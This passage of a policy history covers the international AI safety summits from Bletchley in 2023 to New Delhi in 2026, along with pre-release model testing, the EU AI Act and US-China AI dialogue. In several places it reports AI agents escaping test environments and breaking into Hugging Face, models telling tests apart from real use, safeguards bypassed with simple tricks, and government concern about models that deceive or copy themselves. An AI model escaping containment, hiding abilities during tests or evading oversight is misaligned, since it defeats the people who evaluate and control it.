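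The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own policies, which might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also promised to support a research network and to meet again in 2024, the only promise with a date. They said that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities. The G7's code, published two days earlier, was much more specific about what developers should test for.

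The declaration does not mention the agency that Guterres had welcomed in June. The governments referred four times to "existing international fora" as the place for cooperation. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, the term Britain had used for its own policy in March. Clifford told the MPs that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

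### Who signed it

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, according to the UK government's published list of signatories and its press release at the time (UK government, 2023). Accounts that give 29 countries have probably counted the EU as one. TechFinitive's *Governments vow to safety test AI. Now for the tricky bit* gives 27 governments and the EU, perhaps because it leaves out Britain, the host. New Zealand joined in October 2024, so there are now 29 countries.

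Only eight of the 15 countries that had debated AI in the Security Council in July signed the Bletchley Declaration. Russia, which had questioned whether there was a threat to discuss, did not sign. Neither did Ecuador and Mozambique, the two Council members that had themselves raised existential danger. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories. Because Britain could choose its guests, a common text was much easier to reach than it would have been at the UN.

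### Two days and two guest lists

About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, officials, executives, academics and campaigners met at roundtables to discuss misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of control and the effects of AI on society. They then discussed what governments, companies and scientists should each do about these risks. Seven leading developers had published their safety policies a few days earlier, and participants pressed other developers to do the same.

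Researchers from Britain's new AI Safety Institute opened the roundtables with demonstrations. In one, a model given hints about users' social class offered less ambitious advice to those who seemed working class. Clifford described this demonstration to the MPs to rebut reports that the organisers had left bias out of the summit. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with him, said much of the institute's early work had not yet been peer reviewed.

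On the second day, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a meeting about the scientific report with ministers from all the countries, including China, while Sunak chaired a session on testing with a small group of governments and the companies. Some press reports had suggested that China refused to sign up to testing. Clifford told the committee that there had been no disagreement, because the British had always intended the testing session for "like-minded" countries only.

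He described the reason as "less about a disagreement, and more a jurisdictional issue". Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, he said, and no Western AI company served customers inside it, so each side could deal with its own companies. He added that the tests would be intrusive and that the countries in the room had "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation". Speaking as a non-expert, he thought China's own rules were already much stricter than anything in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict what its models can say. Restrictions on political speech may not stop a model from helping someone grow a virus.

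Security cooperation explains who was invited to the session better than jurisdiction does. Australia, Singapore and South Korea took part, although none of the companies came from those countries. Few governments would want to show a rival how they test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The jurisdictional argument has also become weaker. Chinese developers now release many models that anyone can download, and the testing agreement does not include these companies. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warn that systems from abroad could spread through the British economy.

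Participants at Bletchley could not agree on what to do about open-source models, the first unresolved question Clifford mentioned to the committee. Supporters of open release argued that people should be able to see how powerful systems work and adapt them, without depending on a few American companies. Opponents called it "irreversible proliferation", because a developer cannot take a model back once others have copied it. The declaration does not mention the subject, and the chair's summary records only that there was a debate.

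Clifford's principle was that governments should test a model in the form the public will get. If a company offers only a chatbot, testers can use the chat window. If it plans to release the model's weights, testers need the weights too, because users will be able to retrain the model and remove its safeguards. This is sensible, but Clifford also said that Britain was not asking for any company's weights at that stage. British testers therefore had no arrangement for models released this way, which no one can recall. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, a paper from MPs, still listed weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British policy.

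### The testing agreement

The governments in Sunak's session were the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine companies, while the official statement has ten because it lists Google DeepMind separately from Google.

Clifford gave the MPs two reasons why companies should not test alone. One was Sunak's argument that only governments know enough about threats to national security. The other was that competition had given companies a financial reason to shorten testing. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, but with several rivals in the market, each extra month of testing would delay sales.

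Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and Clifford told the committee that the companies had agreed to this for their next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is vaguer. It states that participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together, and acknowledged that potential risks should be assessed before and after a model's release. It also states that governments plan to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", but it includes no promise by any company to give anyone access to a model.

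The closest thing to a promise from the companies is in the chair's summary of the whole summit, where Britain wrote that they "would support" independent testing of their next models and welcomed their commitments to work with the institute. A company that later withheld a model could argue, with some justification, that it had only contradicted Britain's description of the agreement.

The participants also did not say which models count, how long before release testers should get them, what kind of access is enough, or what should happen if a model does badly. Governments would share results with other countries "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately", but nobody has to publish anything. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had agreed in good faith. In August or early September 2026 he took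 a job with one of them. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described it as a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He took the job almost three years after giving his evidence, so it is not a reason to disbelieve him about 2023.

Under a clause that attracted little attention at the time, governments were to ensure that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries", and to work with other governments "as appropriate". Since most of the companies were American, this gave the US government the leading role. Britain's access to their models would depend on the goodwill of the companies and, as it turned out, of the White House.

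### What the companies delivered

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had started testing unreleased models by its third progress report, according to a summary by the trade association techUK, *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. In its *Fourth progress report*, published in 2024, AISI said it had tested one frontier model before release and seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. In a separate exercise that April, it tested models that were already public and found that even basic tricks could get round their safeguards.

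That spring there were reports that some companies had not given the institute the access that Sunak had announced. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish its reasons. The request appeared in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of the committee's final report before the election. The MPs wrote that the reports, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission, according to Computer Weekly. The government replied that many details were too commercially sensitive to publish, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. It named no company, so the public still does not know whether any refused.

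The number of tests still grew. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to a written answer to Parliament from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. This figure combines tests done before and after release, so it is hard to tell from it how well the Bletchley agreement was kept. Nobody can calculate the share of frontier models the institute tested before release without also knowing how many came out in the same period.

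In at least one case, Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, the institute was not given access beforehand, as TIME confirmed in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. That August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter in which 60 parliamentarians said the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Google had let the institute test Gemini Ultra before its launch, so access evidently depended on the model as well as the company.

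By 2026 the institute looked well established. A minister told Parliament in May that it was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model (parliamentary debate of 20 May 2026). "Engaged with" may mean less than "tested", but the institute's tests had found dozens of weaknesses in unreleased models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

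In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the British until US agencies finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the White House's request may not have been the only reason. The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. British access resumed after 17 days.

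The seventeen-day interruption matters less for its length than for how easily it happened. A new model can go on sale within weeks of its final tests, so a longer interruption could have let several be released without the institute examining them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access and do more to build a British industry of independent testers. That would make the institute more useful in other ways, but private testers would also need the companies' permission.

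### Bengio's report

The ministers in Donelan's session agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) statement calls the report international and independent. Yoshua Bengio would chair it. Sunak said the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, inspired the idea.

Clifford was right to be "slightly careful" about the comparison with the IPCC. The IPCC takes years to produce each full assessment, and governments approve its summaries line by line. Bengio had about six months to produce his report. Each country could nominate an expert, preferably an academic without large commercial interests, to an advisory panel. A separate group wrote the report with help from a small British secretariat. The report would summarise existing research and suggest priorities for further work, but make no policy recommendations.

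The MP Aaron Bell asked whether a report that needed the agreement of 28 people would be out of date by the time it was published. Clifford said this risk was why the next summit was only six months away, and why Britain had not left the work to the new UN advisory body. He also expected the report to appear just before the next generation of models, when governments would most need it.

An interim edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told MPs that the first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. Another followed in February 2026.

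In the interim edition, the experts found no strong evidence that existing models made it easier to obtain a biological weapon than an internet search did. In January 2025 they reported that some models could write better laboratory plans than people with doctorates in the field, though it was unclear how much this would help a beginner. In the 2026 edition they noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make such weapons. The evidence on misuse became more worrying with each edition, though much of it still came from written tests rather than laboratories.

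The experts still disagreed in 2024 about whether loss of control might lead to catastrophe. In 2025 they broadly agreed that existing systems were not capable of it, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. In early 2026 they still thought existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but warned that tests might miss a dangerous ability because models had become better at telling a test from real use. Five months later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The break-in ended within days, so it was not the lasting loss of control the experts had in mind, but it was closer than anything they had been able to cite.

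Bengio had signed both the call for a pause and the statement on extinction, so sceptics had reason to expect the report to take his side. The disagreements it published are the best evidence that it did not, but they also limit what governments can do with it. A minister who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is will find several positions and no figure, and can choose whichever position suits existing policy. This is still better than early 2023, when ministers had to choose between open letters.

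### Breakthrough or missed chance?

Sunak told the summit that its achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". Clifford, more modestly, thought it mattered most for putting AI safety on the international agenda, and said that in the summer he would probably have been happy with that alone. By his measure the summit succeeded, since governments agreed to hold two more summits and the scientific report continued after the government that commissioned it left office.

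Sunak's claim to the first international statement on all these risks needs some qualification, because the G7's code already covered weapons and self-replicating models, though only seven countries and the EU had negotiated it. The breakthrough at Bletchley was that the United States and China endorsed the same warning, which they could do because it required neither of them to change anything. Clifford hoped that Chinese and Western testing standards might come closer over time, but he thought China was unlikely ever to join the same testing regime.

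Others thought Britain had missed a chance to make rules. At the hearing on 8 November, the MP Tracey Crouch complained that the government had left an AI bill out of its plans for the coming year, although the committee had asked for one. Greg Clark, the chair, said Britain was falling behind the United States, which was already giving detailed instructions to its agencies. Mian replied that the government had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

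According to the chair's summary, several participants suggested going further than the agreement, by giving voluntary commitments a legal basis and testing models during training as well as afterwards. Some proposed that governments should presume certain models dangerous until proven safe. The participants left these proposals to later summits.

A treaty was never realistic, because Clifford had arrived in the department only ten weeks before he gave evidence and both the Americans and the Chinese would have had to accept it. A British law requiring developers to submit models for testing was much more feasible, and the case for one has grown stronger. Ministers seemed to accept this for a while, and in July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark still promised AI legislation in a written answer to Parliament. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs, found in November 2026 that Britain had no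 legal framework for frontier AI. It also found that voluntary cooperation guaranteed neither access to models before release nor action when the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

The government has not been persuaded. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. But he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations (the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing on the BBC. He argued that most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to their technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)).

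Reynolds has a point, since a company could decide that Britain is too small a market to be worth the trouble. A British law would also not have stopped the White House in September. But companies that went along with the request would have stood to lose British sales, because they could not have sold an untested model there. Whether they would have cared depends on how much British revenue is worth to them, and ministers have published no estimate of that.

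The last complaint was that the summit gave little room to people already affected by AI. When the MP Dawn Butler raised this at the hearing, Mian answered that campaigners had attended and that the split between present and future risks was "massively oversold". Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others also announced an £80 million programme to work with innovators and institutions in Africa. But Clifford's list of questions the summit had not answered included the gap between countries that make AI and those that only receive it.

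Narayan, the minister who inherited the policy, later sided with the critics on this. In February 2026 he praised Bletchley as a remarkable moment of British leadership but also called it "a very insular, elite conversation", according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that witnesses had not yet checked. But by then his own government had moved the institute away from work on bias. Clifford had used a demonstration about bias to show that the summit took present harms seriously.

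## 2024–2026: what later summits kept and dropped

The summits after Bletchley were much less exclusive. By late February 2026, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration from the fourth summit, in New Delhi. That declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". But at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments were still addressing catastrophic risk, and they described the dangers more precisely than they had at Bletchley.

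### Seoul: thresholds for stopping

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit. On the first day they announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Most of the companies from Sunak's session at Bletchley signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. So did Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

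Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" unless safeguards reduce it, explain how it chose those thresholds, and give examples. It would assess its models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that its safeguards brought the risk back below the threshold. If no safeguards could do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

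The G7's code had no such stopping point. Under the Seoul commitments, a developer should publish in advance the level of risk it would not accept, so that outsiders can hold it to that level. But the developer chooses the level, decides whether its safeguards work, and can change its approach later if it publicly explains why. A developer losing ground to a competitor has a reason to be lenient in all three decisions.

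Governments offered to help set the risk thresholds that companies had been choosing for themselves. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds. If governments had agreed on shared thresholds, companies could no longer have chosen their own.

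The ministers also said that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. At Bletchley, governments had referred only vaguely to "unintended issues of control". The later language may be clearer partly because China did not have to agree to it. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024).

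The leaders' own text, the Seoul Declaration, had even fewer supporters, with only ten countries and the EU listed (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The summit also gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety, which Bletchley had not done.

### Paris: from safety to "action"

The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no shared thresholds. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* takes "action" to mean adopting AI. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to discuss opportunity, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. He invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and announced €109 billion of investment in France.

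The declaration published by the AI Action Summit (2025) does not mention frontier models or the dangers that had led to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, such as weapons and loss of control. Its priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, and making AI sustainable "for people and the planet". Governments praised the two earlier summits as essential to cooperation on safety and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. The one risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. CSIS goes slightly too far in writing that safety seems to have disappeared from the official documents, since governments still named it as a value and as an achievement of the earlier summits.

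Most of the discussion of those dangers took place at side events elsewhere in Paris. There were around 100, some run by the French government and others independent of it, and some focused on the risks of frontier AI, especially loss of control. CSIS reports that many of the companies had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented its framework at the summit. They used the stage to show new products instead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign.

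J. D. Vance, the new American vice president, told the leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He said he was there to talk about opportunity, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", as the Law Gazette reported. He also criticised European laws on online content and personal data, and left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke.

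The United States declined to say why it did not sign the declaration. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the objection to diversity as widespread speculation. Vance's speech is better evidence of the administration's views, and his objections went well beyond the declaration's wording.

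Britain also refused to sign, but explained why. A spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The government said it agreed with much of the declaration, and it signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it difficult to work out what ministers disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

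RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have been defending what it began at Bletchley by refusing to sign. That fits Britain's complaint about national security, since the declaration omits weapons and cyberattacks. But Britain could have signed and published its reservations. Refusing alongside Washington also spared it a disagreement with the new US president, and it may have refused for both reasons.

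### New Delhi: almost everyone signs

India named its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a shift since Bletchley from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's impact in the real world. The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) covers seven subjects, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to computing. The subject closest to safety is "Secure and Trusted AI". Under that heading, governments recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies, but did not say what the systems should be secure against.

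In the New Delhi Declaration, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. This made it easy to endorse, and the United States, Britain, China and Russia all did, although Russia had told the Security Council in 2023 that it opposed any supranational oversight of AI. The number of endorsing countries and organisations reached 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

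*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that frontier companies made two new promises. They would publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems, and improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The second has some bearing on safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. Neither deals with weapons or loss of control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed such risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the risks did not make it into the official outcome. Stuart Russell was more positive, calling it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

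The four texts compare as follows. For Seoul, the table uses the ministers' statement, which says more about risk than the leaders' declaration.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic dangers named | "Catastrophic" harm, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; problems of control | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight | None | None |
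| Duties on developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety; openness encouraged | A "particular responsibility" for safety; governments to promote outside evaluation | None new; earlier voluntary commitments noted | None; voluntary measures recognised |
| Follow-up | Research network; summits in 2024 | Proposals on risk thresholds; shared testing guidelines | UN panel and dialogue; studies of jobs and energy | Voluntary platforms and guides |
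| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 91 countries and organisations |
| United States and China | Both | United States only | China only | Both |

Other counts of the Paris signatories are slightly higher. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed at Bletchley but are not on the Paris list above. The Bletchley Declaration is still the only one of the four texts that warns of catastrophe and has both American and Chinese support.

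### Why catastrophic risk dropped out

Donald Trump's election in November 2024 came too late to explain the change of subject. In May 2024, ministers in Seoul were already referring to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit in France". Nor did France write a text that suited the Trump administration, which refused to sign it. The election is a much better explanation for that refusal. Britain's change of government in July 2024 should have worked against the change of subject, since Labour had promised binding rules.

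Rishi Sunak blames the breadth of the agenda. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, he argued that some people had used the concern about security to bring in social questions they cared about, and that this had turned a bipartisan subject into a partisan one. His account fits the reported American objections to "diversity", but not Vance's speech, in which Vance dismissed safety itself.

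The hosts' priorities explain more. The host chooses the subject, and catastrophic risk survived in Seoul, which Britain co-chaired, but not in Paris or New Delhi, where Britain was not a chair. France and India both wanted to attract investors, and Indian ministers expected over $200 billion in two years. India also wanted to speak for countries that use AI but don't make it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated on 10 February, already has the same weak wording on security as the final text, so that wording was not a late concession at the summit. Negotiators may have removed something stronger from an earlier draft.

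Commercial competition helps explain the hosts' priorities. In Paris, von der Leyen said that leadership in AI was "up for grabs" and presented plans for €200 billion of European investment, most of it private. Countries also competed over AI in 2023, but Britain could then hope to gain influence by talking about the technology's dangers, which a host has less reason to emphasise when it is asking companies to build data centres.

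Developing countries had a real grievance. According to the UN, António Guterres told the Paris summit that most of them were "left out in the cold". Their demands are a good explanation for what governments added to the later texts but not for what they removed, since India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all supported the Seoul statement, in which ministers wrote about both biological weapons and sharing AI's benefits.

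The lack of a catastrophe also mattered. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* counts over 7,900 documented AI incidents in 2024, up from about 400 in 2019. More than 60% involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. A minister reading these figures would see plenty of harm, but little resembling the scenarios discussed at Bletchley. Still, ministers wrote their most explicit warning in May 2024, when no catastrophe had happened either. The absence of a disaster probably made it easy for hosts to change the subject, without being their reason for doing so.

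### What Europe made law

The European Union took a different course with its AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, regulated AI according to its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley, negotiators settled a long argument over how strictly to treat such models by creating two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as having a copyright policy, but those whose models pose "systemic risk" have many more.

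Under the act, a model belongs to the higher level if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is close to the Bletchley definition of frontier AI. The act presumes that a model meets this test if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. About 2,900 of the leading chips of 2023 could perform that many operations in 100 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also assign models below the threshold to the higher level.

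President Biden's threshold was ten times higher. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold and well below the American one. The Europeans were covering the kind of model people already used in 2023, while Biden was mostly preparing for the next generation. The lower threshold will also catch more models as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission uses its power to change it.

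Developers of models with systemic risk must:

- test them, including by trying to make them misbehave
- assess and reduce the risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the models against theft and attack.

These duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their sale, and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need a licence from the Commission to release a model.

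The debate of 2023 clearly influenced the recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain the law without creating duties of their own. One recital lists the risks that "international approaches" had identified. It repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", then follows the G7 code almost item by item, including lower barriers to making weapons, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that affect an entire city. Lawmakers thus took wording from two unenforceable texts for a law that the Commission can enforce. The act's fines owe less to 2023, since the EU had been planning a binding law for years.

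Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice, which makes the dangers more explicit. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and finished it in July 2025. They singled out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Five months earlier, the EU had signed the Paris declaration, which does not mention the first three. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the act.

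### Sunak's later view

Sunak still does not favour a law of this kind. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he told a Bloomberg columnist in November 2025 (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). He said companies were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models. This was firmer than his position in 2023, when he said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

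Sunak sounded less sure by about May 2026, when he recorded the podcast with Smith. Anthropic had recently built Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave only selected organisations access to it. Smith pointed out that no American law had required this restriction, and that it depended on the company's good sense and persuasion from the White House. He doubted that such an approach would last. Sunak agreed that "we probably can't just have an ad hoc approach to this anymore".

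Sunak wanted a threshold for which models to cover, an independent expert body, preferably linked to government, to test them, and a framework that could change with the technology. He still thought the European law was too long and heavy-handed. He did not explain what should happen to a company that refused to submit its model. Without any consequence, the framework would be much like the one he had set up in 2023, but most people would call a power to compel the company regulation. He also defended Anthropic's conduct, while admitting that people would expect this from him as its adviser.

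### The United States and China in 2026

Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from American companies' tests. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It would cover risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

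The White House said the two leaders had decided to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their dialogue on super intelligence is therefore about AI in general, not necessarily about machines far more capable than people.

The incident channel may prove more useful than the dialogue. If an American company's AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, but only if the company noticed the escape and told its own government in time.

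Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a television interview afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). What they agreed there is much less certain, because this is one official's account and not the text of an agreement.

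Bessent described a rule for armed forces, much narrower than the safeguards Xi had urged in September. That same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Even if both governments follow the rule as Bessent described it, it would not apply to the companies whose agents escaped that summer.
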